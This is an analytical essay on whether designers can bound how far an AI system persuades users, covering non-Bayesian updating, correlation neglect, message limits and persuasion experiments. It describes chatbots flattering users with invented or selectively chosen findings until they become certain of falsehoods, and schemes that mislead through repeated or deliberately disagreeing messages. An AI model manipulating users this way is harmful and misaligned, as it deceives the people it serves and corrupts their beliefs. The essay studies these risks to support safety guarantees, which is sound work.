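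These formulas follow *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020), which shows that under all three rules, for a given prior, the listener's belief depends only on the belief a Bayesian would have reached from the same message. The persuader can therefore plan as if the listener were Bayesian, then convert each Bayesian belief into the listener's actual belief at the end. Some errors do not fit this pattern, such as correlation neglect, where people count related messages as independent evidence.

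### How the ceiling depends on the exponents

Let the prosecutor report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction q of the innocent ones. The likelihood ratio of that report is 1/q. A judge who follows the Grether model convicts if her posterior odds are at least even:

(1/q)^β × (3/7)^α ≥ 1

The largest q that satisfies this is (3/7)^(α/β), and the ceiling on convictions is 0.3 + 0.7q.

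| α | β | Share of innocent defendants reported guilty | Ceiling on convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | approaching 1 | approaching 1 |

The judge always acquits without an investigation, so each ceiling is also the largest possible persuasion effect. The ceiling depends only on the ratio α/β, so a judge who gives half the proper weight to both the evidence and her prior is exactly as easy to persuade as a perfect reasoner, although most of her beliefs are wrong. The bound therefore depends entirely on which ratios H excludes. To promise a ceiling of 0.65, the designer must exclude everyone whose ratio is below about 0.82, and if H includes every positive α, the guarantee is vacuous.

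The table also assumes that the prosecutor reports once. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) lets him report in steps, with the judge updating after each one. The number of steps makes no difference if the judge is Bayesian, or more generally if her α is 1, whatever her β. But if α is below 1, two steps are always better for the prosecutor than one in the courtroom example, because every update discounts the prior again, even when the report contains no information. With α = 0.5, an empty report moves the judge's belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.40, and a second one moves it to 0.45. Adding one empty report before a well-designed one raises the conviction rate from 0.76 to 0.87, and adding four raises it to 0.98. With enough empty reports, the prosecutor can bring the rate as close to 1 as he likes.

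Kobayashi regards this as an extreme outcome that may call for a limit on the number of steps or for a different rule. It would be odd if people drifted towards fifty-fifty whenever someone told them nothing. A designer who wants a guarantee can enforce a limit on steps, but needs evidence about people to choose a different rule. The problem is not limited to the Grether model. Kobayashi shows that the persuader can also do strictly better in steps under affine distortion towards the prior, and Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, find such gains in several standard settings. A bound proved for single messages therefore does not automatically carry over to a conversation.

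### Estimates from the laboratory

Most of the evidence about α and β comes from a task that the psychologist Ward Edwards popularized in the 1960s. One urn holds 70 per cent red poker chips and 30 per cent blue, and another holds the reverse. An experimenter picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. When asked how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn, most people say 70 or 80 per cent. The correct answer is 97 per cent, so their β is between 0.25 and 0.41.

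*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews decades of such experiments and pools the results of 16 papers in which participants saw all the signals at once. The average β was 0.20 and the average α was 0.60. When participants were paid for accuracy, the averages were 0.38 and 0.43. So people typically underweight both the evidence and the prior. In eight papers where signals arrived one after another, β ranged from 0.25 to 1.23 (weighted average 0.53) and α from 0.51 to 1.88 (weighted average 0.88).

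Putting these figures into the courtroom formula gives very different ceilings.

| Experiments | β | α | Ceiling on convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signals at once | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| All signals at once, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| One signal only, paid for accuracy | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Signals in sequence | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The single-signal row is only a rough guide because it combines Benjamin's β for samples of size one with his α for paid experiments in general. But it is arguably the best match, because the prosecutor's report is a single signal. In that row, the average participant is easier to persuade than a perfect reasoner. In the sequential studies, combining the lowest α with the highest β would give a ceiling of 0.79, and combining the highest α with the lowest β would give 0.30, which is what complete honesty achieves.

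Benjamin concluded that under-inference is by far the dominant bias. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) noticed that the evidence for this conclusion lacked weak signals. Benjamin's review lists more than 500 experimental treatments, from 21 papers, with two possible states and symmetric signals, and none of them used a signal that was right less than 60 per cent of the time. Augenblick and his colleagues therefore showed 500 people, who started from even odds, signals of 16 strengths, including very weak ones. Participants under-inferred when the signal was right more than about 64 per cent of the time and over-inferred when it was right less often. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

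If strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the fitted curve is:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

A signal that is right 90 per cent of the time should move someone from even odds to 0.90, but on this curve she reaches only 0.83. A signal that is right 51 per cent of the time has a strength of 0.040, but she treats it as 0.076. Fifty-five of these weak signals, if independent, carry as much information as the strong one, but someone who over-read each of them would end at 0.985 rather than 0.90. The real figure would probably be lower, since participants in another treatment under-reacted to the number of signals. Still, much of what a chatbot says in an ordinary conversation is likely to be weak evidence, the kind older experiments left out.

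### Whether an estimated range justifies a cut-off

Suppose a designer in 2019 had read Benjamin's review and excluded everyone with β above 1.3, a little beyond the highest sequential estimate. Two years later, Augenblick and colleagues found that the average participant responded to very weak signals as if β were about 2. The designer's mistake would have been in the exclusion argument's premise about messages, because the estimates described how people respond to fairly strong signals, and a system can send weak ones.

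A more basic difficulty is that β varies with the task. Benjamin uses the exponents to describe how far answers depart from Bayes' rule in a given task, and does not treat them as constants that explain behaviour. He discusses an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people a sample of cards drawn from one of two decks. Two thirds of the cards in one deck carried a particular letter, compared with one third in the other, and people judged how likely it was that the sample came from the first deck. Different groups saw samples of 6, 12 and 60 cards, and two thirds of each sample carried the letter. The correct answers are 80 per cent, 94 per cent and practically 100 per cent, but the median answers were 68, 70 and 70 per cent. The implied values of β are 0.54, 0.31 and 0.06, so anyone who picks a cut-off for β also has to say which messages it holds for.

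An average β can also hide differences between people. The standard error of Benjamin's β in paid experiments is 0.028, but that measures uncertainty about the mean, not how much people vary. In several of the sequential studies, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer when a signal arrived. If half of a group has β = 0 and the group's average is 0.53, the other half averages 1.06. Researchers disagree about how far this explains under-inference in general. One study attributed it entirely to the people who did not change their answers, while others still found it after excluding them. Augenblick and colleagues found that people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which rewards checking one's first intuition, over-inferred more from weak signals and under-inferred more from strong ones.

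Experience also changes the size of these errors, which bears on the stability premise. Augenblick and colleagues found smaller errors in both directions among participants who had done more rounds. Benjamin describes an older study in which participants learned the correct answer after each of 60 problems. Their under-inference disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems, but they then over-inferred on a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right. They had learned to give more extreme answers without learning to reason better. A warning or tutorial for users of an AI system could have a similar effect.

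Finally, the tasks are unlike persuasion. Participants know the contents of the urns, have no stake in which urn was chosen, and face an experimenter who draws chips at random. A chatbot's user has to guess how informative a reply is, and the chatbot chooses the reply. Researchers have observed base-rate neglect and over-inference in many ordinary adults, so the estimates are good grounds for putting people in H, but they are much weaker grounds for leaving anyone out.

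### Why no single rule is the safe worst case

A designer who cannot defend a cut-off might look for the most persuadable listener in H and prove the bound for that listener alone. If every other listener in H were harder to persuade, the guarantee would cover them too.

De Clippel and Zhang consider people who move only part of the way from their prior to the Bayesian posterior. They show that the less these people move, the harder they are to persuade, provided the persuader cares only about what the listener does. If the class of human models H contained only such people, the perfect Bayesian would be the worst case.

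In general, though, there is no such ordering. De Clippel and Zhang show that for any two different rules in which distinct Bayesian posteriors always lead to distinct beliefs, the persuader does better against the first in some situations and against the second in others. Such rules include Bayes' rule, the Grether model with positive exponents, and affine distortion with χ below 1. They illustrate this with a manager who must decide whether to start a venture and, if so, whether Abe or Bob should run it. Success and failure are equally likely beforehand. The manager prefers Bob if she is very optimistic, with a belief above 0.8, and Abe if she is moderately optimistic. Abe designs the preliminary study. He gains 1 if he runs a good venture and loses 2 if he runs a bad one.

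With a Bayesian manager, Abe's best study brings her belief to exactly 0.8 with probability 5/8 and to 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.25. A less rational manager, who moves only nine tenths as far from her prior, reaches 0.8 when the evidence supports 0.83. Abe can then give her more accurate evidence without losing the job to Bob, so Abe's expected payoff rises to 0.30 even though she is harder to persuade.

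The order can also reverse when the persuader does not care about the facts. In the courtroom, base-rate neglect with α = 0.5 raises the ceiling from 0.60 to 0.76. But suppose an investor is 70 per cent sure that a fund is sound and will put in her savings only if she becomes 90 per cent sure. If she is Bayesian, a promoter can get her to invest with probability at most 0.78. If she has α = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.75, because she underweights a prior that already favoured the fund. Testing a system only against base-rate neglect would therefore miss the Bayesian investor, who is more vulnerable.

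A completely gullible listener, who adopts whatever belief the speaker names, is the worst case everywhere. But including her makes the guarantee vacuous.

A more promising approach is to limit the size of the error without specifying a formula for updating. De Clippel and Zhang consider a persuader who wants a guaranteed payoff and knows only that the listener's belief lies within some distance of the Bayesian posterior. A designer can instead calculate the most that a persuader could achieve with any such listener. If the judge's belief is never more than e from the correct one, she convicts only when the correct belief is at least 0.5 − e, so the ceiling on the probability of conviction is 0.3/(0.5 − e). For e = 0.05 that is 0.67, and for e = 0.1 it is 0.75. This class covers every updating rule whose errors are small enough, including rules that nobody has thought of. But the errors in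 Edwards's urn problem are around 0.2, and at e = 0.2 the ceiling is 1. Those errors came from updating too little, so the designer could try to allow large errors only in that direction, but the results for weak signals are evidence against doing so.

### What could count against Bayesian updating

How strict an assumption Bayes' rule is depends on what the listener may believe about where the message came from. Suppose a judge hears "the library closes at six", and her belief that the defendant is guilty jumps from 0.3 to 0.9. She may still be following Bayes' rule perfectly, if she thinks people say this sentence 21 times as often when the defendant is guilty.

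In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) prove that if nothing restricts how participants understand an experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, even behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. They also show that standard updating makes predictions that can fail if the experimenter limits what participants can suppose, plausibly by generating the information in front of them, such as by drawing chips from an urn. Users don't see how a chatbot's replies are generated, so in a real conversation their assumptions about those replies remain largely unrestricted. A class H of all Bayesians, with any assumptions about the speaker, therefore includes somebody very close to the obedient person, and the content premise fails again.

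There is a way to test people's updating without knowing what they saw. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed it, and Augenblick and colleagues describe it in their study of weak signals. The idea is that someone who keeps changing her mind should be learning something. Two quantities measure this:

movement = sum of the squared changes in belief

uncertainty reduction = initial value of belief × (1 − belief), minus its final value

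For a Bayesian, movement in beliefs equals reduction in uncertainty on average, whatever process produces the signals. Movement is the sum of squared changes in belief, and the uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p). For example, suppose a belief of 0.25 moves to 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. Movement is 0.0625 either way. Uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and ends at 0 or 0.25, which averages 0.125, so the average reduction is also 0.0625. Someone who swings between 0.4 and 0.6 ten times has a movement of 0.4 and a reduction of zero. One such person may have been unlucky, but a large group of them is not Bayesian with accurate expectations.

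Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to more than 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and over 4 million daily prices of stock index options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was probably weak, and too little near the end, when news was strong. Laboratory experiments show the same pattern at far lower stakes. However, market prices also reflect attitudes to risk, and we cannot infer from them how any one person thinks.

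The test can miss persuasion. The gap between movement and uncertainty reduction equals the sum, over all steps, of (1 − 2 × current belief) × (change in belief). A system that pushes people from 0.3 to 0.5 in one step produces a gap of 0.08, which looks like over-reaction. Pushing them from 0.6 to 0.9 in one step gives −0.06, which looks like under-reaction, and pushing them from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step gives exactly zero. The test can therefore reveal that something is wrong with a group's beliefs, but passing it does not show that nobody is steering them.

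The equality also assumes that people's expectations about the signals are right on average, so someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly can still fail the test if they have mistaken beliefs about the speaker.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this situation. The paper was motivated by real cases, almost 300 by one project's count, in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. A common explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

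In the simulation, a user wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts at 50 per cent. In each round:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing each claim with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each supports the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
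3. With probability π it flatters her by reporting whatever will most strengthen the opinion she voiced, even if it must invent the finding. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim.

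A user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial treats each reply as an honest draw, so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of one claim or the other. She becomes 99 per cent sure of the false claim once she has seen twelve more replies supporting it than supporting the true one. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens more often as π rises, and its rate reaches 0.5 at π = 1. The replies then contain no information about the world, and which claim she becomes certain of depends on what she said early on.

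The other kind of user knows that the chatbot may flatter her, but not how often (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then uses the replies to infer both π and the answer to her question. Her rate of false certainty stays at about 0.015 or less for every π. It is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, and falls from 0.6 upwards because heavy flattery is easy to notice. She then discounts the replies and her belief stays near 50 per cent, so she avoids the false belief but learns very little.

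These users have the same prior and reason equally well. They differ only in what they assume about the speaker, and that changes the worst rate by a factor of more than 30. The better-informed user does so well because a Bayesian with a correct model of the speaker is well calibrated. When she is 99 per cent sure of something, she is wrong at most one time in 100. If she starts from even odds, her chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of a falsehood is therefore at most 1 in 99, whatever the speaker's strategy. For the user who is unsure about π, this limit applies to the average over the values she considers possible, so the rate for a particular π can be somewhat higher. The limit does not apply to the user who wrongly assumes impartiality. A guarantee for "Bayesian users" therefore has no definite bound unless it specifies what those users believe about the system.

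Real users are somewhere in between, and it is hard to say where. Chandra and colleagues note that two people in well-known cases came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling. Other research they cite found that some people who notice flattery become more sceptical, while others accept it or even like it. A designer could warn users, but would still have to show that the warning gives them the right model of the speaker.

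Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helps less than one might expect. When it must choose between two true pieces of evidence, at least one supports the false claim in 64 per cent of rounds, so a flatterer can support a false opinion with a true fact that often, compared with 40 per cent for an impartial chatbot. The trusting user's rate of false certainty is lower under this restriction but still rises with π. For the informed user, selected truths are more dangerous than inventions, probably because the selection is harder to detect. In this model, the messages left in M after a filter removes false statements still do harm.

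Chandra and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they describe their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how robust real people can be. Someone who assumes impartiality but has β = 0.5 needs 23 more replies for the false claim than for the true one before she is 99 per cent sure of the false claim, whereas the Bayesian needs only 12. A person who ignores chatbots is immune. The informed Bayesian makes the best use of the evidence, but she isn't always the hardest to mislead. The rates also depend on arbitrary settings, such as the even prior and the strength of the evidence, so although they show that rational people can be vulnerable, they don't estimate how many users are.

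### Language models that follow the equations

Simulations like this need a formula for every message, but real persuasion happens in words. Cheng and colleagues tried to connect the two with a simulated court. They split each trial record into pieces of testimony and presented them over three rounds, with either the most damaging or the most favourable evidence first. They gave the language models playing the court instructions that included Bayes' rule, affine distortion, motivated updating or the Grether model, with various parameter values.

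Large models could approximately follow the equations from instructions alone, but small ones mostly could not. Further training on the equations reduced the small models' errors in belief by 26.5 per cent for parameter values outside the training set. Without instructions, the large models' beliefs correlated moderately with those Bayes' rule would give. An uninstructed model is therefore a doubtful substitute for people, whose errors are often much larger.

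Simulated listeners of this kind are useful for finding violations of a guarantee. If H includes people with α = 0.5 and β = 2, a developer can instruct a model to update that way and search for messages that shift its belief by more than ε. Each such message is a possible counterexample, which the developer can check against the equation in case the model misapplied the rule. Simulated listeners can also be used to train better persuaders. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade a varied set of simulated listeners, and the trained models changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more on average than models trained only against Bayesian listeners.

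The method cannot show which kinds of listeners exist. The human participants in the study checked the labels on the evidence, such as how strongly a statement pointed to guilt, but the study did not test whether people update by any of the equations. If a model neglects base rates when told to, that is evidence only that it can follow the instruction, and it would also follow an instruction to use an exponent that no human has. The developer still has to choose the range of α and β using evidence from people.

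## People who treat related messages as independent evidence

If two newspapers print the same agency report, a reader of both has one piece of evidence. Someone who counts it twice shows correlation neglect: treating messages that share a source, or that somebody chose together, as independent evidence. She responds to a single message as a perfect Bayesian would, so researchers who show each person only one message cannot tell her apart from the ideal judge. But there is no useful bound on how far a persuader can move her with many related messages.

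Base-rate neglect also removed the bound in Kobayashi's model, but only if uninformative reports change people's beliefs. Correlation neglect removes the bound without that assumption, and experiments have found it in many people. It is therefore the hardest test for any rule about whom a designer may leave out of H.

### Repetition in the courtroom

Suppose the prosecutor presents m investigations that look separate but always agree. Each one reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction q of the innocent ones. The judge knows how reliable each report is but treats the reports as independent, so she multiplies her odds of guilt by 1/q for each "guilty" report. The m reports together affect her exactly as one report affects a judge with α = 1 and β = m in the Grether model. She therefore convicts as long as q is at most (3/7)^(1/m), and the highest conviction rate the prosecutor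 can achieve is 0.60 with one report, 0.76 with two, 0.83 with three and 0.94 with ten. The formula comes from an example in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, which shows that this maximum tends to 1 as the number of reports grows.

Ten unanimous "guilty" reports give her little reason to suspect that the investigations are related. Each investigation returns "guilty" for 92 per cent of innocent defendants, so even ten independent investigations would all return "guilty" for 43 per cent of innocent defendants. A unanimous "innocent" would be strange, because independent investigations of this kind would almost never produce it, but she acquits in those cases anyway.

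A large number of messages is not dangerous for every listener. Azrieli and Das consider a person who moves only part of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior after each message. If the defendant is innocent, her belief in guilt cannot rise on average, however many messages the prosecutor sends. By their argument, a judge who updates this way from a prior of 0.3 convicts at most 60 per cent of innocent defendants, and so at most 72 per cent of all defendants. Adding such people to H raises the ceiling from 0.60 to at most 0.72, while adding people with correlation neglect removes the ceiling.

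### A persuader who wants people to be wrong

The prosecutor wants the same verdict whatever the facts, but Levy and colleagues' main theorem covers persuaders with any aim. The persuader can pick any target belief for each possible state of the world. With enough messages, he can bring the person's belief as close as he likes to the target for the true state, with a probability as close to 1 as he likes. For example, he could convince people that a drug is dangerous if it is safe, and safe if it is dangerous.

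Levy and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The person acts as if the state is 1 when she thinks the probability of state 1 is at least 2/3, and as if it is 0 when she thinks that probability is at most 1/3. In between, she takes a neutral action. The persuader succeeds if she takes the action that suits the wrong state.

With one message, he succeeds a third of the time. To move her belief to 2/3, the message must be right two times in three, so it can mislead her one time in three.

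With two messages, he can send the same one twice. Each copy has to multiply her odds by only √2, so it needs to be right only 58.6 per cent of the time, and he succeeds in the other 41.4 per cent. Levy and colleagues call this amplification. Repeated weak messages can be as convincing as a strong one, and they can be wrong more often. But repetition alone can't raise his success rate above one half, because a message that points to state 1 must be more common when the state is 1.

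With three messages, each right two times in three, he reaches one half by making some of them disagree. He arranges them as follows.

| True state | Three for 0 | Two for 0, one for 1 | One for 0, two for 1 | Three for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In state 1, half the time only one of her three messages is correct, and half the time all three are. On average two of the three are correct, so each message is as reliable as she thinks. When she sees two messages for 0 and one for 1, she halves her odds on state 1 twice and doubles them once. Her odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, so she gives state 1 a probability of 1/3 and acts as if the state were 0. But this pattern occurs only in state 1, so she is wrong whenever she sees it, which is half the time in that state. State 0 is the mirror image, so she is wrong half the time there too.

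Levy and colleagues call the second ingredient negative correlation. When the persuader misleads her, he includes one correct message, which isn't enough to change her conclusion but counts towards the messages' accuracy. When he lets her reach the right answer, he sends three correct messages, although one would have been enough. Both tricks let him mislead her more often while keeping each message's track record good. Someone who understood the arrangement would never be wrong, because the number of messages for 1 is odd in state 1 and even in state 0.

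With ten messages, each right 60 per cent of the time, Levy and colleagues' design misleads the receiver two thirds of the time by sending six wrong messages and four right ones. The same split succeeds more often, 69 per cent of the time, if each message is right 58.6 per cent of the time. With 100 messages, each right about 53 per cent of the time, a split of 53 wrong to 47 right succeeds 89 per cent of the time. The success rate approaches 100 per cent as the number of messages grows.

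### How many people neglect correlation

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for this error with students in Bonn, who estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and unbiased estimate. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw A's number and three messages from intermediaries, each the average of A's number and one of the others, so they saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

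The second group could work out the original numbers, since they knew how the intermediaries worked and had passed a quiz on it. Both groups therefore had the same information, and the rational answer for both was the average of the four estimates, 7.75. Someone who ignores the shared source and averages the four messages would answer 9.88, because A's high number gets too much weight. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks.

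Enke and Zimmermann measure neglect on a scale where 0 is the rational answer and 1 is the answer of someone who completely ignores the link between messages. Most students were near one end or the other. Using a statistical model with two types of people, Enke and Zimmermann estimated that 17 per cent of the students were close to 0 and 83 per cent were at about 0.79. They also varied the task, with about 47 students seeing linked messages in each version.

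| Version of the task | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Four computers, four linked messages | 0.68 |
| The same with triple the stakes | 0.65 |
| The same, but students start when they have finished reading | 0.24 |
| Two computers, two linked messages | 0.00 |
| Two computers, four linked messages | 0.25 |
| Four computers, alternating between linked and independent messages | 0.02 |

Higher stakes made students spend longer on the task but did not reduce their neglect of the link between messages. Drawing their attention to the link almost eliminated this neglect. In the alternating version, the instructions explained both arrangements and told students to check which one applied, which was enough for most of them to answer rationally. They evidently could do the arithmetic but had trouble noticing that they needed to.

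The third row suggests that these figures are imprecise. The messages were the same as in the first row and only the timing of the start differed, yet the median fell from 0.68 to 0.24. When people cluster at two extremes, the median can move a long way if a modest number of them switch from one extreme to the other. There is much stronger evidence that a large naive group exists than there is for its exact size.

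Other studies find the same error outside number puzzles. In another experiment by Enke and Zimmermann, people read real newspaper reports of economic forecasts. Two of these involved the same research institute, and people again showed signs of double-counting. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when all the support came from one primary source as when it came from several independent ones. A University of New South Wales follow-up, described in *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), found that independent sources did convince people more once they understood that the sources had gathered their evidence separately.

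People do account for correlation in some tasks. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, 100 people watched pairs of stars on a screen and judged whether a source on the left or the right had produced them. The correlation between the positions in a pair changed from trial to trial without warning. After little training, participants adjusted for this almost correctly and underestimated the correlations only slightly. That skill may not carry over to reading, where people have to infer a claim's source from the text.

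### The persuader chooses the complexity

Suppose a designer tests future users on the version with two messages and finds median neglect of 0.00. The designer concludes that users notice shared sources and leaves correlation neglect out of H. The system then sends users four messages instead of two. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, the same change raised average neglect by 0.34, even though the calculation was no harder and one of the messages was the right answer.

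Enke and Zimmermann gave each version to different students, so they did not observe any individual switching. But the students came from the same pool, and the most likely explanation is that many people who handle two messages correctly would fail with four. A human model describes how a person responds to every message, so each of these people follows a single model that is careful with simple messages and naive with complex ones. If they were tested only with simple messages, they would seem to belong in the class of careful reasoners because the test would not reveal their naive responses.

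This is a problem for the stability premise of the exclusion argument. People's responses can change within one conversation, not just over years of use, and the system can cause the change merely by saying more.

The persuader also chooses the subject and how strongly the messages are correlated. Bolte and Fan found signs that people neglect correlation between pieces of good news about themselves, although the effect was small and disappeared when the subject was unrelated to their self-image. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) gave people ten forecasts of a company's earnings and told them exactly how the forecasts were correlated. Participants gave too much weight to strongly or moderately correlated forecasts and too little to weakly correlated ones. The best explanation was that they ignored correlation almost completely and misjudged the forecasts'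 precision. A designer who tested only weakly correlated messages could easily conclude that people are too cautious about shared sources.

### Whether to leave the model out

The first argument for leaving this model out concerns the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the person ignores correlation between messages completely but knows exactly how reliable each message is on its own. It also assumes that the persuader commits to a joint design of the messages in advance and can send as many as he wants. Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case.

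None of the experiments described here had a persuader, and none led anyone to a false belief chosen by the experimenter. In Enke and Zimmermann's tasks, naive students made larger errors than rational ones but were still right on average, because A's number was as likely to be too high as too low. In the example, the true number of items was 10, so the naive answer of 9.88 was closer than the rational one. Enke and Zimmermann also tested only positive correlation, whereas the persuader who wants people to be wrong in both states needs messages that disagree in a planned way.

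Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. A persuader with a fixed aim, such as selling a product, can rely on repetition without planning disagreement, and the experiments tested repetition of a shared source. A deployed AI system also comes closer to commitment than a human prosecutor does, because the same trained policy answers every user and people can learn from experience how reliable its individual statements are.

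The bound still fails if the judge only partly ignores the repetition. Suppose she gives each report half the weight she would give an independent one. Twenty copies then have the same effect that ten had before. With any constant discount, the persuader only needs more copies. His probability of success can be bounded well below 1 only if the discount grows quickly enough with the number of copies that their total weight stays below a fixed limit, however many there are.

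A designer who wants to exclude correlation neglect therefore has to show that it weakens as the number of messages grows. The existing evidence suggests the opposite, since neglect rose when Enke and Zimmermann added messages and was nearly complete when Hossain and Okui used ten. There is little evidence on more than ten messages. *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* reports that the vast majority of experiments on how repetition affects belief have tested only one additional exposure to the same words. A chatbot can make the same point in new words every day.

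People might also learn from experience. The persuader with 100 messages has to make them unanimous in 11 per cent of cases, which would look bizarre to anyone who expected independent sources. But Enke and Zimmermann also had students trade on their estimates in a market and told them the true value after every round, and found little if any learning.

Recent work with AI leaves the question open. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. They estimated how much weight people gave to the AI's information, and how aware people were that some of it overlapped with what they already knew. People gave the AI's information only 0.285 times the weight a rational person would. The data provided little evidence about awareness,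 because there was not much overlap.

Low trust of this kind slows a persuader but doesn't stop him. If the judge gave each report 0.285 of its proper weight, the persuader could still achieve a conviction rate of 0.82 with ten copies, and 35 copies would have the same effect as ten at full weight. Kong and colleagues also show that low trust can compensate for double-counting. Teaching people to trust an accurate system more could therefore make them easier to mislead with repeated evidence.

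Simulated listeners are not yet a good substitute for people who treat related messages as independent evidence. Cheng and colleagues labelled which pieces of testimony in their trials were redundant or correlated, but none of the four updating rules in their main tests represents a person who ignores those links. Uninstructed language models may also discount related messages more than people do. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), several agreeing messages had less effect on most models than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the models discounted the messages somewhat for shared sources. A developer who tested a persuasive system on such models could underestimate its effect on people who do not discount related messages.

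The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether a hundred linked messages would lead a real person to an arbitrary conclusion. Excluding a model requires stronger evidence than keeping it, so correlation neglect should stay in H.

### Limiting the messages instead

Keeping the model in H makes the guarantee vacuous only if the system can send any number of linked messages. If it can send at most m, a short proof gives a bound on what any arrangement of them can achieve.

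- Take an innocent defendant and any one message. The likelihood ratio of guilt to innocence, averaged over what the message might say, is at most 1. The mean of the m ratios therefore also averages at most 1.
- The judge multiplies the m ratios together, and she convicts only if the product is at least 7/3.
- An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean. So whenever she convicts, the mean of the ratios is at least (7/3)^(1/m).
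- A positive quantity that averages at most 1 can be that large with probability at most (3/7)^(1/m).

The prosecutor got exactly this share of innocent defendants convicted by repetition, so no other arrangement can do better. The same steps work for other priors and thresholds. For example, if a patient thinks her medicine is 5 per cent likely to be harmful and will stop taking it only if she becomes 95 per cent sure that it is, the product of the ratios must reach 361.

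| Linked messages allowed | Ceiling for the judge | Ceiling for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The limit does little for the judge, who was easy to persuade from the start. It is useful for the patient, because a designer who promises ε = 0.2 can allow three linked messages. Such limits work best when a person would make the harmful choice only if strongly convinced of something they now find unlikely. The designer still needs evidence about people's priors and how they read a single message. If the patient also treats weak messages as twice as strong as they are, as Augenblick and colleagues' participants did, each message counts as two and the ceiling for three messages is 0.41.

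The limit has an advantage over exclusion because the designer can enforce it, whereas nobody can enforce how people reason. How restrictive the limit is depends on which messages count as linked. Independent messages need not count, because people are right to treat them as independent. But a system links even independent studies when it chooses which ones to mention, so a cautious designer would count nearly everything a chatbot tells one user about one question. A conversation with a hundred replies would then be in the bottom row of the table.

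A system could send fewer messages by combining them, for instance by saying that five articles make a claim and that all five rely on the same agency report. This counts as one message only if the user takes it as one. Experiments could check that far more easily than they could show that nobody neglects correlation. The limit also has to apply to all channels combined. If a user consults three assistants built on the same model, each may keep to its own limit of three while she receives nine linked messages and takes them for the views of three independent advisers.

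## What measured susceptibility shows about individuals

A designer who cannot determine how people reason could instead measure how much a system changes their views. If thousands of people talk to the system and nobody's views change much, that seems like a good reason to leave models of highly susceptible people out of H. This argument assumes that the people tested represent the people who will use the system. It also needs evidence about individuals, but most experiments report averages.

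### How far people move on average

By far the largest of these experiments took place in the UK. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

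On average, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points further. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions they had tested would move people 15.9 points, and would move those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

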